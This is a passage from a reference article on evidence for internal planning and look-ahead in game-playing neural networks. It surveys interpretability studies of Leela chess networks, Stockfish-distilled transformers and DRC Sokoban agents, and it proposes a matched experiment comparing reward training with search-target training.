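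Later work on a newer Leela network, BT4, fits this reading. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated the network's layers with sparse features. Only a few of these features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". For each candidate move, they picked the 100 features that most influenced its probability. The sets for the two leading moves shared only 7% of their features, and less than 2% when the network gave one move a clearly higher probability. In those cases, switching off a feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, and features for the rival move by 1.8%.

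So BT4 seems to assess its candidate moves in parallel, with little exchange between them. That would count as internal search only on a generous reading of "compare". It also doesn't resemble MCTS, in which the results for one move help determine how much the others are searched. Lin and colleagues also report a position in which their method recovers the kind of look-ahead found in T82, but their main measurements concern candidate moves and don't test how far ahead each assessment reaches.

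### Correct moves that the last layers discard

A network may still play a different move when its look-ahead finds the winning one. In a 2025 study, since revised, Sandmann and colleagues examined T82 with a version of the logit lens. This method takes the activations after a given layer, removes the contributions of all later layers and passes the result to the network's output stage, showing which move the network would choose if it stopped there. Play improved with depth, from a rating of 609 after the first layer to 2,268 for the full network, but in many puzzles a middle layer ranked the right move first and the final output did not.

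Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using the same filters as the original study, and repeated the look-ahead experiments on them. They found look-ahead in many of these failures too. The third move's target square was again unusually important, and zeroing the special weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. The probe found the third move's square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

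About 87% of the puzzles with forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of them Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safety, which helps in ordinary games but leads to the wrong move in these puzzles. To test this explanation, they shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered the solutions to 71.7% of the puzzles.

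Puzzle solutions are often aggressive, so steering the network towards aggression could produce right answers by itself. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same intervention solved 519 more and lost 129. It recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in that set, but also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. The higher rate on forgotten puzzles suggests that the intervention often uncovers a solution already present in the network, but its success on the others suggests that this is only part of its effect.

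Sandmann and colleagues also ran Leela's self-play search on each forgotten puzzle to compute the training target it would have produced. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. These positions probably never occurred in training, but if they had, the target would almost always have favored the correct move.

A network that had thoroughly copied the search's answers would share the search's strengths in new positions, but T82 does not share them here. Its mistakes come from how it generalised from other labels, not from the search that would have labelled these positions. This generalisation gave it a preference for safety that its own look-ahead fails to overcome.

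A case from BT4 looks similar. White can checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, yet the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher. Lin and colleagues traced the low probability to a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, part of the defence around White's king. When they switched the feature off, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6%.

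### A test of the value output

The commenter p.b., who argued that Leela may only recognise patterns several moves long, also tested Leela's value output. If Leela picks the first move of a checkmate because it has found the checkmate, its estimate of White's winning chances should be high, but the estimate could stay low if it picks the move because such moves tend to work.

For the test, p.b. collected 193,704 composed chess problems from the website of Schwalbe, a German association for chess composition. Composers design these problems to be hard to solve by intuition, and the positions look unlike those in normal games, so a network that relies on familiar patterns should struggle. After removing problems with invented rules and checking the solutions with the engine Stockfish, p.b. had 54,424 left. In many of these, White wins with any move, and the challenge is to find the fastest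 checkmate, which Leela was never trained to do. Only 1,895 had a single winning move, and 1,274 of those were checkmates in fewer than ten moves.

Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. p.b. expected longer checkmates to be harder to find if Leela were calculating, but it found their first moves more often than those of short ones. Its estimate of White's winning chances was around 40% in the checkmate problems it solved, however long the checkmate, and around 30% in those it missed. When White had far fewer pieces, the estimate dropped to nearly zero even if Leela had chosen the winning move. p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation cannot account for a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles, but acknowledged that the network may mix pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead.

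Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard to be informative. Leela may often get the first move right because it looks natural, without representing why it wins. The original study had avoided such lucky guesses by filtering its puzzles with a much weaker network. p.b. had considered a similar filter, but expected critics to object that it would select the problems on which networks of this kind do badly.

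Jenner and p.b. disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. He objected to "ruling out" a larger role for look-ahead on the basis of one unusual set of problems. p.b. thought that a network that had truly learned to search would at some point discard stored knowledge it no longer needed, as small networks do on some toy tasks. He doubted that Leela had reached that point.

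p.b.'s results do count against a Leela that calculates each checkmate to the end and reports what it found. They say less about the limited look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues measured, which reaches a few moves into forcing lines. A solution that runs for nine moves by each side is out of its range in any case, and the first move would then have to come from something else. The missing jump in the value output is harder to explain away, at least for the short checkmates. Finding a winning move and recognising a won position may be partly separate abilities in this network.

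The forgotten puzzles, where policy and value disagree in the opposite direction, provide some evidence of that separation. When Sandmann and colleagues played out the candidate moves and rated the resulting positions with the value output, the correct move scored higher than Leela's own choice in 97% of cases.

### Networks trained on Stockfish's evaluations

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a second family of search-distilled chess networks. They labeled the training data with Stockfish 16, an engine that combines a very fast search with a small evaluation network. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion labels, each an estimate of the player's winning chances after one move. A transformer learned to predict the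 label from the position and the move. To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, while the version of Stockfish that supplied the training labels solved 99.8%. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so the network was not recalling stored positions.

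Ruoss and colleagues varied the size of the network and the amount of data, and found that strong play requires a large network and a lot of data. They also compared training targets using a smaller network of 9 million parameters. It solved 83.3% of puzzles when trained to predict the value of every move, 77.5% when trained to predict the value of the position, and 65.7% when trained to predict only Stockfish's best move. Much of the advantage of training on move values seems to come from having more data, because one position supplies about thirty move values but only one best move. A comparison with equal amounts of data largely supported this explanation.

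Ruoss and colleagues then changed the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with sixteen, then fell slightly with thirty-two. They remark that a transformer might carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers, so a deeper network could search further. The results are compatible with that, but a network without look-ahead may also need several layers to work out which pieces attack and defend which squares.

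All of these measurements are of the networks' output. Ruoss and colleagues did not probe the networks for future moves or intervene on their activations, and no later study appears to have done so. Jenner and colleagues suggest that these networks may look ahead too, since the largest is close to T82 in architecture and strength. Testing this would be worthwhile because training on game results is a rival explanation for Leela's look-ahead, and these networks' training labels contain no game results.

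### Networks trained on puzzle solutions and human moves

A more recent experiment did look inside a network trained only on single moves. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image-editing model on pictures of chess puzzles. The model receives a picture of the board and paints the squares of the solution's first move. The puzzles come from Lichess, which builds them from human games using computer analysis, so these labels also derive from an engine's search, though the model never trained on that search or on the rest of the solution.

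Razlighi and colleagues trained probes on a model's activations to find the squares of the opponent's reply and of the solver's next move. As a stricter baseline than a random network, they gave the same kind of probe a description of the board and the correct first move. The score for ranking the right squares near the top was 47.1% with the activations and 41.4% with the description for the next move, and 47.8% and 40.9% for the reply. The activations do hold extra information about later moves, but much of what a probe can read from them is also predictable from the description. These figures are not directly comparable with Leela's 92%, because the networks, puzzles and measures differ. The researchers also did not disrupt these activations to see whether the model's choice would change.

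Their behavioural tests are stronger. One test removed or moved a single piece in each of thousands of puzzles. The image model kept the original solution 82.3% of the time when it was still the best move, but only 35.3% of the time when the change made another move best. Copying the move from the most similar training position produced the original solution at nearly the same rate in both cases.

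They also sorted puzzles by how deep Stockfish had to search to choose the right move. The table gives the share of first moves found by a related video model and by a simple rule that plays checkmate if possible, otherwise the best capture, otherwise a check.

| Search depth Stockfish needed | 1 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–9 | 10–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video model | 69.2% | 47.5% | 44.1% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
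| Simple rule | 42.3% | 23.4% | 23.6% | 18.9% | 24.1% |

The model is far more accurate than the rule, but beyond the first column its accuracy barely depends on depth. By p.b.'s reasoning, that is evidence against step-by-step calculation. In checkmate puzzles, however, accuracy fell from 92.4% for mate in one to 64.4% for mate in four or more. Depth appears to affect these models in some kinds of position but not others, so it is a poor test of look-ahead unless researchers also control for the type of puzzle.

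When networks are trained on human games, their labels don't come from a search program. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, which has a design based on AlphaZero's but learned to predict the next move a human would make. It plays without search. If Maia looked ahead, that would show that look-ahead does not require search targets. It would not show that reward alone is enough, because human players calculate before they move, and their moves reflect that calculation much as visit counts reflect the results of MCTS.

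The closest study so far, Litman's *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), examined Maia-3, a later version of Maia that takes a player's rating as an input and imitates play at that level. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how the score of a given move changed. At higher ratings, the heads that mattered were deeper in the network. For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, their average depth increased by 0.88 layers in the eight-layer network. The study did not test for future moves.

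Deeper processing could be a sign of longer look-ahead, so Litman checked whether the shift depended on the number of moves in the solution. The shift was about the same for checkmates in one, two and three moves. The deeper heads' contribution seems to depend on the kind of tactic, and whether any of them represent future moves remains untested.

### Which accounts the evidence leaves standing

The simple form of the absorbed-answers account holds that the network only matches features of the present position to search targets. This fails for T82 on the hard puzzles it solves, because its choice of a first move depends on information about a specific later move. That information travels to the first move's square along a route that researchers can cut. p.b. defends another form of the account, still possible, in which the network recognises patterns that extend over several moves. The reuse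 of the same heads at different depths makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The simple form also remains possible for Leela's ordinary play and for the Stockfish-trained networks, in which nobody has looked for future moves.

This evidence is consistent with both the search-dependent account and the any-signal account, since both predict that T82 looks ahead. They differ only in what they predict for a network with Leela's design but no search targets, which nobody in these studies trained.

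## Planning in Sokoban agents trained on reward alone

Researchers have also looked for plans inside other networks, trained on reward alone. Most of this work uses Sokoban and the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network design that Guez and colleagues introduced. Any planning these networks do has to come from the reward, their design and the levels they play.

### The DRC network

An LSTM is a recurrent network that keeps a memory from one step to the next. Learned gates control what enters and leaves this memory. A ConvLSTM arranges the memory in a grid. In Sokoban the grid matches the board, so each square has its own block of memory. The network updates every block with the same filter, which reads that block and its eight neighbours.

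DRC(D,N) stacks D of these layers and runs the whole stack N times before each action. One run of the stack is called a tick. DRC(3,3) chooses a move as follows:

1. Two convolutional layers turn the picture of the board into an encoding $i_t$, with 32 numbers for each square.
2. The first ConvLSTM layer updates its memory from the encoding, its own previous memory and the latest output of the third layer. The second layer then updates from the first layer's output, and the third from the second's.
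3. The stack runs twice more on the same encoding, with the same parameters.
4. A small ordinary network reads the third layer's output together with the encoding. It produces a probability for each action and an estimate of the return.

If $s$ is the memory of all three layers and $f_\theta$ is one tick, then

$$s_t = f_\theta(f_\theta(f_\theta(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

The network therefore performs nine layer updates before each move. Its memory also persists between moves, so it can continue an unfinished computation while the agent walks. The filters spread information only one square per update, but a shortcut also gives each layer a summary of the whole board.

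Training uses the policy gradient on the agent's own rewards. Guez and colleagues discounted future reward by a factor of 0.97 per step, so a reward 50 steps away counts for about 22% of its value.

### Levels solved and extra thinking time

Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and several other networks on 900,000 generated levels and tested them on new ones.

| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
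|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without a grid | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | 12% | 56% |

The CNN is a plain convolutional network, and the ResNet is a deeper one with shortcuts between its layers. Neither has a memory. I2A, ATreeC and VIN all have planning machinery built in: I2A predicts future frames with a learned model, ATreeC expands a small tree inside the network, and VIN repeats the steps of a classical planning method. All three scored well below the general-purpose convolutional networks, though I2A's developers had earlier reported 90% with a somewhat different training setup. DRC(3,3) learned much faster than any of the others, but the ResNet finished within three percentage points of it without a memory, so the final score is weak evidence of whether a network plans.

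The tests of generalisation are more informative. When Guez and colleagues cut the training set to 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) solved 6.5 percentage points fewer of the new levels than of the training levels. For DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points. It is unusual for the larger of two networks to overfit less when data is limited, though the same thing happened when Guez and colleagues trained both to imitate an expert. On levels with seven boxes instead of the four used in training, the success rate fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and 18.5% for DRC(1,1).

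Guez and colleagues measured the gain from extra thinking time by making trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board did not change, but the network kept running. On medium-difficulty levels, this raised the share solved by about 5%. The LSTM without a grid did not improve.

This shows that DRC plans, by the behavioural definition that Guez and colleagues chose. It is weaker evidence about the network's internal computation, because a network that only recognises patterns might also need several ticks to spread information across the board, and so would also benefit from a delay before its first irreversible push.

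### Plans inside the agent

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps and guessed in advance what a plan inside it might look like. In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends on the squares around it, so they expected the agent to plan with information about individual squares. DRC's memory suits this kind of plan because it has a place for each square. The researchers gave every square two labels: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers had to run each episode to the end before filling them in.

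Each probe had only 160 parameters. It took the 32 numbers that one layer stored at one square and scored the five possible values of a label. The probes predicted both labels far better than the same kind of probe did from the raw board, but that baseline is weak because one raw square contains almost no information about its surroundings. Probes that could also read the neighbouring squares did hardly better, so the network stores the plan for a square at that square.

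The labels read out across the whole board form a map of arrows. The arrows mostly connect into routes from particular boxes to particular targets, and they change from tick to tick. In one level, the first map showed a box going down a corridor, the shortest way to a target, but the box would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from getting behind it. Over the following ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that worked. Bush and colleagues treat such cases as signs that the agent evaluates its plans. They also saw routes growing forwards from boxes, backwards from targets, and in several parts of the board at once. This resembles parallel bidirectional search, in which a program searches from the start and from the goal until the two searches meet.

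These observations come from examples, many in levels that the researchers designed to make the plans easy to see. For a broader measurement, they held the agent still for the first five steps (15 ticks) of each of 1,000 episodes. The maps predicted the agent's later behaviour better as the ticks went by. Agents also solve more levels after such a delay, which suggests that they use the time to improve their plans and not only to settle on one.

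The strongest evidence comes from changing the plan. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the same place, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then added the probe's "never" pattern to the memory of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. When the route was the agent's own path, the intervention succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. When it was a box's route, the success rate was 56% in the first layer and 81% in the third. Random patterns of similar size worked about 30% of the time on the agent's path, and 4% of the time on the box's route in the third layer. In the examples they inspected, the rest of the map changed to fit the intervention, as expected if the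 agent had formed a new plan.

Hand-built levels with two clear routes are an easy test. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder one with 24,000 interventions in the hardest standard levels. Changing the planned direction of a box changed its actual direction 49% of the time. Changes that would have got the box stuck tended to fail. The success rate was 82.5% when an attempt counted as successful if the box could be sent in at least one new direction that did not obviously trap it. Changing the agent's own planned steps worked only 7% of the time. The plan therefore seems to consist of the boxes' routes, and the agent's own moves follow from them. The box probe also predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

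### When planning appears and why the agent paces

Taufeeque and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) for two billion steps and measured the gain from extra thinking time during training. Six extra thinking steps eventually raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, close to the original figure. Most of the gain appeared within the first 70 million training steps, or 3.5% of training. After that, it grew a little more on hard levels and then levelled off, while on medium levels it slowly shrank. The researchers speculate that the network was getting better at choosing when to use extra thinking steps, and so needed a forced delay less.

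Bush and colleagues found similar timing. They saved a copy of their agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies whose plans the probes could read most clearly also gained most from extra computation time. This correlation is some evidence against the view that the plans are a by-product, but it does not prove that one measure depends on the other, because both rise as the agent gets better at the game.

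Trained agents also sometimes start a level by walking in a loop, returning to the same square without touching a box, even though each step reduces the reward by 0.1 points in this version of the game. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the loop gives the agent more time to plan, and they tested this idea in several ways.

The researchers collected 13,702 loops in medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five steps. On hard levels, the plan was worse than usual when a loop began. The box probe scored 51% at those moments, compared with 68% at comparable moments without a loop. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during loops and by 0.60 otherwise. When the researchers forced the agent to stand still for six steps first, about three quarters of the early loops disappeared. When they replaced a loop with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then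 followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of the levels.

In a last test, the agent was retrained with an extra action, standing still, that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more the agent stood still instead of walking in loops, while the total time spent on the two stayed roughly constant. A minority of loops seem to be accidents. For the rest, the best explanation is that reward training favoured agents that delay an irreversible push until their plan is ready.

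This also explains why extra thinking time helps. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that the agent solved only with six extra thinking steps. Without them, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early, and the box then blocked the rest of the solution. The extra steps give the agent time to extend its plan past the first easy reward.

### How routes grow and die back

Probes show that a plan is present, but not how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism from the weights of the network from the 2024 study.

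The network's working memory consists of 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number for every square. Many of them can be read directly, without a probe. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The researchers called these path channels and counted 59: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine several directions. When they wiped what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the success rate dropped by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

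A route starts when filters that respond to boxes and targets switch on path channels in the squares next to those objects. Other filters, the plan-extension kernels, then copy the activity onto the next square. One set extends routes forwards from boxes and another backwards from targets. The kernels that extend a route in a straight line are stronger than those that turn it, so a route tends to go straight until something blocks it. Bush and colleagues had inferred this bidirectional search from their maps, and it can now be seen in the weights.

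The kernels also prune routes. Walls put negative values into the path channels. When a route runs into a wall, the same kernels that extended it carry the negative value back along it, and the route fades from the blocked end. In one large test level, a route growing backwards from the target went straight through a junction, then turned and hit a wall. The negative value travelled back and weakened the straight branch, and the other branch took over and joined the route from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network tried to connect the two routes through the wall. They repeated this intervention on fading routes from 512 levels. It stopped the fading 85% of the time in channels that hold plans for the more distant future, but only 49% of the time in channels for roughly the next ten steps, perhaps because negative values have other uses there.

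If two routes for the same box both remain, the path channels for different directions suppress one another at each square until only the strongest is active. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one became inactive within two steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the channels for the two directions, both routes stayed active.

Whether this counts as internal search depends on how much evaluation the definition requires. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the agent does not search, because they found no sign that it held several plans at once or attached a value to each. The 2025 results show that it does hold two routes at once, and that one displaces the other. But it compares them crudely. In one test, the researchers set up the memory so that a route of 13 squares and a route of 7 each had two squares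 left to complete, and the network chose the longer one. It normally finds short routes because they join up sooner. It does reject impossible routes, so it meets the requirement of Bush and colleagues that a planner evaluate its plans, but it does not calculate the length of each route.

A larger gap is in explaining how the agent orders the boxes. The mechanism explains how the agent finds a route to a target for one box, but Sokoban levels are often hard because the boxes get in each other's way. Taufeeque and colleagues say they cannot yet explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another.

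They found the same kinds of channels and kernels, and the same competition between routes, in four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random initial parameters. Reward training seems to produce this solution fairly reliably in this design. In the network they tracked over time, the connections that make routes compete had formed by 19 million steps, within the first 1% of training.

### New designs and a partial replication

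DRC repeats its computation within each step and carries its memory between steps. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) separated these two features in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*. Their Sokoban agents all made a single pass per step but differed in whether they kept their memory between steps. The agents used about the same amount of computation per step, which the researchers could put into more layers or more units working in parallel.

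Agents with memory did best with two to four layers and gained nothing from more. Agents without memory did worse at every budget and needed more layers; with the largest budget, they were still improving at sixteen layers. The researchers used probes like those of Bush and colleagues to compare a two-layer and a four-layer agent, both with memory. The four-layer agent had a more complete plan at the start of a level, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few steps and earned almost the same reward. So a network can spread its planning over successive moves, provided that the early moves are easy enough to make before the plan is finished.

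In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) removed the memory between moves. Their network is a transformer, like Leela's, but it applies the same block up to sixteen times and stops once its action probabilities settle. They trained it on reward alone, using the same collection of Sokoban levels. It solved about twice as many levels as a transformer with sixteen separate blocks and sixteen times as many parameters.

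Rusch and colleagues trained probes to predict the upcoming pushes of an optimal solution. Between the first and sixteenth loops, accuracy rose from 50% to 75% for the next push and from 30% to 45% for the fourth. For the sixteenth push, it rose only from 27% to 30%, compared with 16% for a probe on the input alone. In levels that the agent solved, the agent also ran more loops when more pushes remained. These results are weaker than those for DRC. The probes were trained to predict an optimal solution rather than the agent's actual moves, and the researchers did not test whether altering the activations would change those moves. Still, the results suggest that information about future moves can build up without a ConvLSTM or a memory between moves.

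In 2026, AI systems came closest to replicating the work of Bush and colleagues. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of language models a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it forms internal plans. The teams had no internet access and were not given the original findings, of which they recovered an average of 8.3 out of 11. They did best at showing that the network represents future actions and less well at using those representations to redirect it. They did not discover the bidirectional search.

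This is some evidence that the basic result does not depend on one group's choice of probes. But Chung is also an author of the original study, and the published paper may have been in the language models' training data. The two studies by Taufeeque and colleagues are stronger evidence because they used newly trained networks and harder levels, although they also share an author with Bush and colleagues.

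### Leela and DRC compared

| | Leela (T82) | DRC(3,3) |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Share of visits each move received in a search, plus game results | Reward from its own actions |
| Domain | Chess | Sokoban |
| Opponent | Yes | No |
| Recurrence | None; one pass through 15 layers | Three ticks per move, with memory kept between moves |
| Network type | Transformer, about 109 million parameters | Convolutional LSTM, about 1.3 million parameters |
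| Data | Games and searches of an earlier Leela model | 900,000 generated levels, played for up to two billion steps |
| Look-ahead found | Target squares of its own later moves, mostly in forcing lines; little sign that it compares lines | Whole routes for boxes, up to 50 steps ahead; it drops blocked routes and chooses between rival ones |

DRC is a counterexample to the claim that a network learns to plan only if a search program supplies its labels. It was trained on reward alone, yet it forms plans, discards those that cannot work and acts on the rest. If anything, the evidence for planning is better for DRC than for Leela, since researchers have traced how DRC builds its plans as well as where it stores them.

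DRC's planning makes the any-signal account of Leela more believable, because it shows that reward alone can produce planning. It is hard to say how much more believable. A copy of Leela's network trained on game results alone might develop the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found, or it might rely on patterns. DRC's plans would be the same in either case, so we can't infer from them which would happen.

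DRC and Leela differ in every row of the table, and any of those differences could matter. It is also unclear whether they learned the same kind of mechanism. DRC extends a route square by square until the two ends meet, while Leela's attention heads move information from the square of a later move to the square of the present one. Mechanisms this different could easily have different origins. Even if they were alike, search targets could still have led Leela to its version.

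### What in DRC or Sokoban may favour planning

DRC's layout suits Sokoban well because a ConvLSTM filter moves information by one square, just as a push moves a box by one square. The game's rules and the network's filters are also the same everywhere on the board. A plan-extension kernel therefore needs little more than "a box pushed right from here ends up there", a small pattern that the network can reuse on every square and at every tick. In chess, by contrast, a bishop may cross the whole board in one move, and whether it can do so depends on every square along its path.

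Guez and colleagues describe the design as general-purpose, and it contains no planning algorithm, but they tuned its settings on Sokoban. Memory alone was not enough, since the LSTM without a grid also has memory but solved far fewer levels and gained nothing from extra time.

Sokoban itself also favours planning. Nothing moves unless the agent moves it, so a route that works now will keep working unless the agent spoils it. The targets are visible from the start, so a search can work backwards from them, whereas a chess player working backwards from checkmate must first guess which of many possible checkmates to aim for. Mistakes are often permanent and waiting loses little reward, so an agent that finishes its plan before it pushes earns more. The agent also earns a point for each box, while self-play chess gives only one result at the end. And with 900,000 levels of varying difficulty,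 an agent can learn from the easy ones first. Guez and colleagues suggest that this natural curriculum is why agents trained on only 1,000 levels did worse, even on those levels, than agents trained on the full set.

Some of these explanations now look less likely. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet on reward. A probe on all its layers scored 84.5% at predicting the future directions of boxes, about as well as a probe on DRC. The ResNet has no memory and makes one pass per move, as Leela does, and its plan formed over the early and middle layers. It solved fewer levels than DRC, 59% against 77% on the medium set. The ResNet and looped transformer results together suggest that recurrence improves DRC's planning but isn't the reason planning appears.

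Researchers have varied the game much less. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of planning in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. Rusch and colleagues also trained their transformer on other puzzles and on robot tasks, but looked for future moves only in Sokoban. None of these studies examined the internals of a chess network trained on reward alone.

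## Matched networks trained on reward and on search targets

Comparing DRC with Leela can't show what search targets contribute, because the two networks also differ in game, size and design. A more direct test is to train one copy of a network on reward and another on search targets, using the same game, and look for plans in each. Researchers have done parts of this experiment, but apparently not all of it.

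### Expert iteration and policy gradients in Hex

The closest comparison of the two training signals comes from Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect two opposite edges with a chain. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) compared a policy gradient with expert iteration on a 9-by-9 board. In expert iteration, as in AlphaZero's training loop, the network learns from searches and then guides the next ones.

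They first trained a convolutional network to imitate plain MCTS, which ran 10,000 simulations per move. The training set had 100,000 positions, each from a different game. One version learned from the share of the search's visits that went to each move, and another from the most visited move alone. The two predicted the search's moves about equally well, but the version trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, equivalent to winning roughly 57% of games between them. When two moves are almost equally good, training on visit shares penalises the network only lightly for confusing them, so training can focus on positions where the choice matters.

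Anthony and colleagues then let the network play, had MCTS label 300,000 of the positions the network reached, and trained it on those as well. This added 120 Elo points. The final network, which ran no search, won 87 of 162 games against the MCTS that had labeled its training positions.

The main comparison started from this network. One set of copies continued training with expert iteration and the other with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method. Both used the same architecture and no value network, and each method had five training runs. For the same number of network evaluations, expert iteration produced stronger networks, and its runs varied little. Anthony and colleagues suggest that the search helps because it evaluates several replies to each move it selects, which keeps the network from adapting too narrowly to its current opponent.

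This comparison shows that search targets are an efficient training signal, but it provides little evidence about copying. The REINFORCE networks had learned from MCTS before their reward training began, so any look-ahead in them could have come from that search. The comparison also measured only playing strength.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, looked inside Hex networks, but only ones trained with search. They studied an AlphaZero agent at 21 points in its training and tested it on nine patterns that Hex players learn. One is the bridge, two stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can connect the stones by taking the other. For each pattern, they trained probes to detect it in the network's activations and built positions to test whether the agent could use it.

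The agent's play improved before probe accuracy did, and play with MCTS improved before play by the policy network alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds these patterns first and the network learns them later. This is good evidence about the order of events in AlphaZero's training. However, they dated each improvement by a 5% rise over its baseline, and a 5% rise in probe accuracy may not be equivalent to a 5% rise in tests passed.

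Even if the order is right, a network without search might have learned the bridge by itself. A bridge is also a pattern in the current position with a known best reply, so a network could learn it without learning to look ahead.

### Imitation in Sokoban

In *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the actions of an MCTS teacher. The teacher used a value network and about 2,000 simulations per step, and it solved roughly 92% of the 250,000 training levels. The trained network solved 84% of Sokoban levels.

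The MCTSnet that scored 84% has a search built into it, unlike an ordinary policy network. It runs simulations using the true rules of Sokoban, and learned components choose which moves to simulate, evaluate the resulting positions and carry the results back to the root. The network used 25 simulations per move. With the same number, ordinary MCTS solved about 30% of levels with a value network, and about 65% when it also had a policy network.

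In a control more relevant to copying, Guez, Weber and their team trained a version of MCTSnet with a sham model, in which every simulated move left the board unchanged and earned no reward. This version had the same number of parameters, could do the same amount of computation and learned from the same labels, but it had no future positions to examine, so it was in effect a search-distilled network. It performed worse than the real MCTSnet, and the study did not test whether it had developed look-ahead of its own.

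In the 2019 study that introduced DRC, Guez and colleagues also trained DRC(3,3) and the smaller DRC(1,1) to imitate an expert, using positions the expert reached while playing the training levels. They measured how often each network predicted the expert's action on test levels. DRC(3,3) generalised better, although both networks had similar training errors on the small datasets. They do not say what the expert was. It may have been a search program or a reward-trained agent, so it is unclear whether these networks were search-distilled.

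In *Learning Generalized Reactive Policies using Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Groshev, Goldstein and colleagues used a different kind of teacher, the classical planning program Fast-Forward. They solved small Sokoban levels with it and trained feedforward networks on the solutions. The best network had 14 layers and solved 97% of new levels with one box and 87% with two. It learned from only 9,000 wall layouts, each with five different starts and goals. The network often avoided dead ends that lay many steps ahead, but Groshev and colleagues did not examine how.

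None of these studies compared plans inside the networks. A limited literature search as of December 2026 found no study that looked for plans in matched networks, some trained by imitation and others on reward.

### The arms of a full experiment

The design below is original to this reference, and no one is known to have run it. It uses five copies of DRC(3,3), four trained on Sokoban in different ways and one left untrained. Sokoban is a good starting point because researchers already know how a reward-trained DRC represents a plan in this game and how to change that plan.

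| Arm | Source of the training signal | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | The rewards that the network's own actions earn | To show what develops without a teacher |
| Visit counts | Visit shares from MCTS | To produce a search-distilled network |
| Agent's actions | Action probabilities of a finished reward-only agent | To provide a teacher without external search |
| Solver's solutions | Shortest solutions from an optimal solver | To provide a teacher that is always right |
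| Untrained | None | To show what probes can find without learning |

The search that produces visit counts as labels needs a value network to judge the positions it reaches, because random play rarely solves a Sokoban level. This value network should be small, stay fixed and show no signs of planning when researchers probe it. Otherwise, the labels could reflect the value network's look-ahead as well as the search. For the same reason, the search should not use the network being trained as a guide, although AlphaZero does. A budget of 2,000 simulations per step, as in the MCTSnets study, would be a reasonable starting point.

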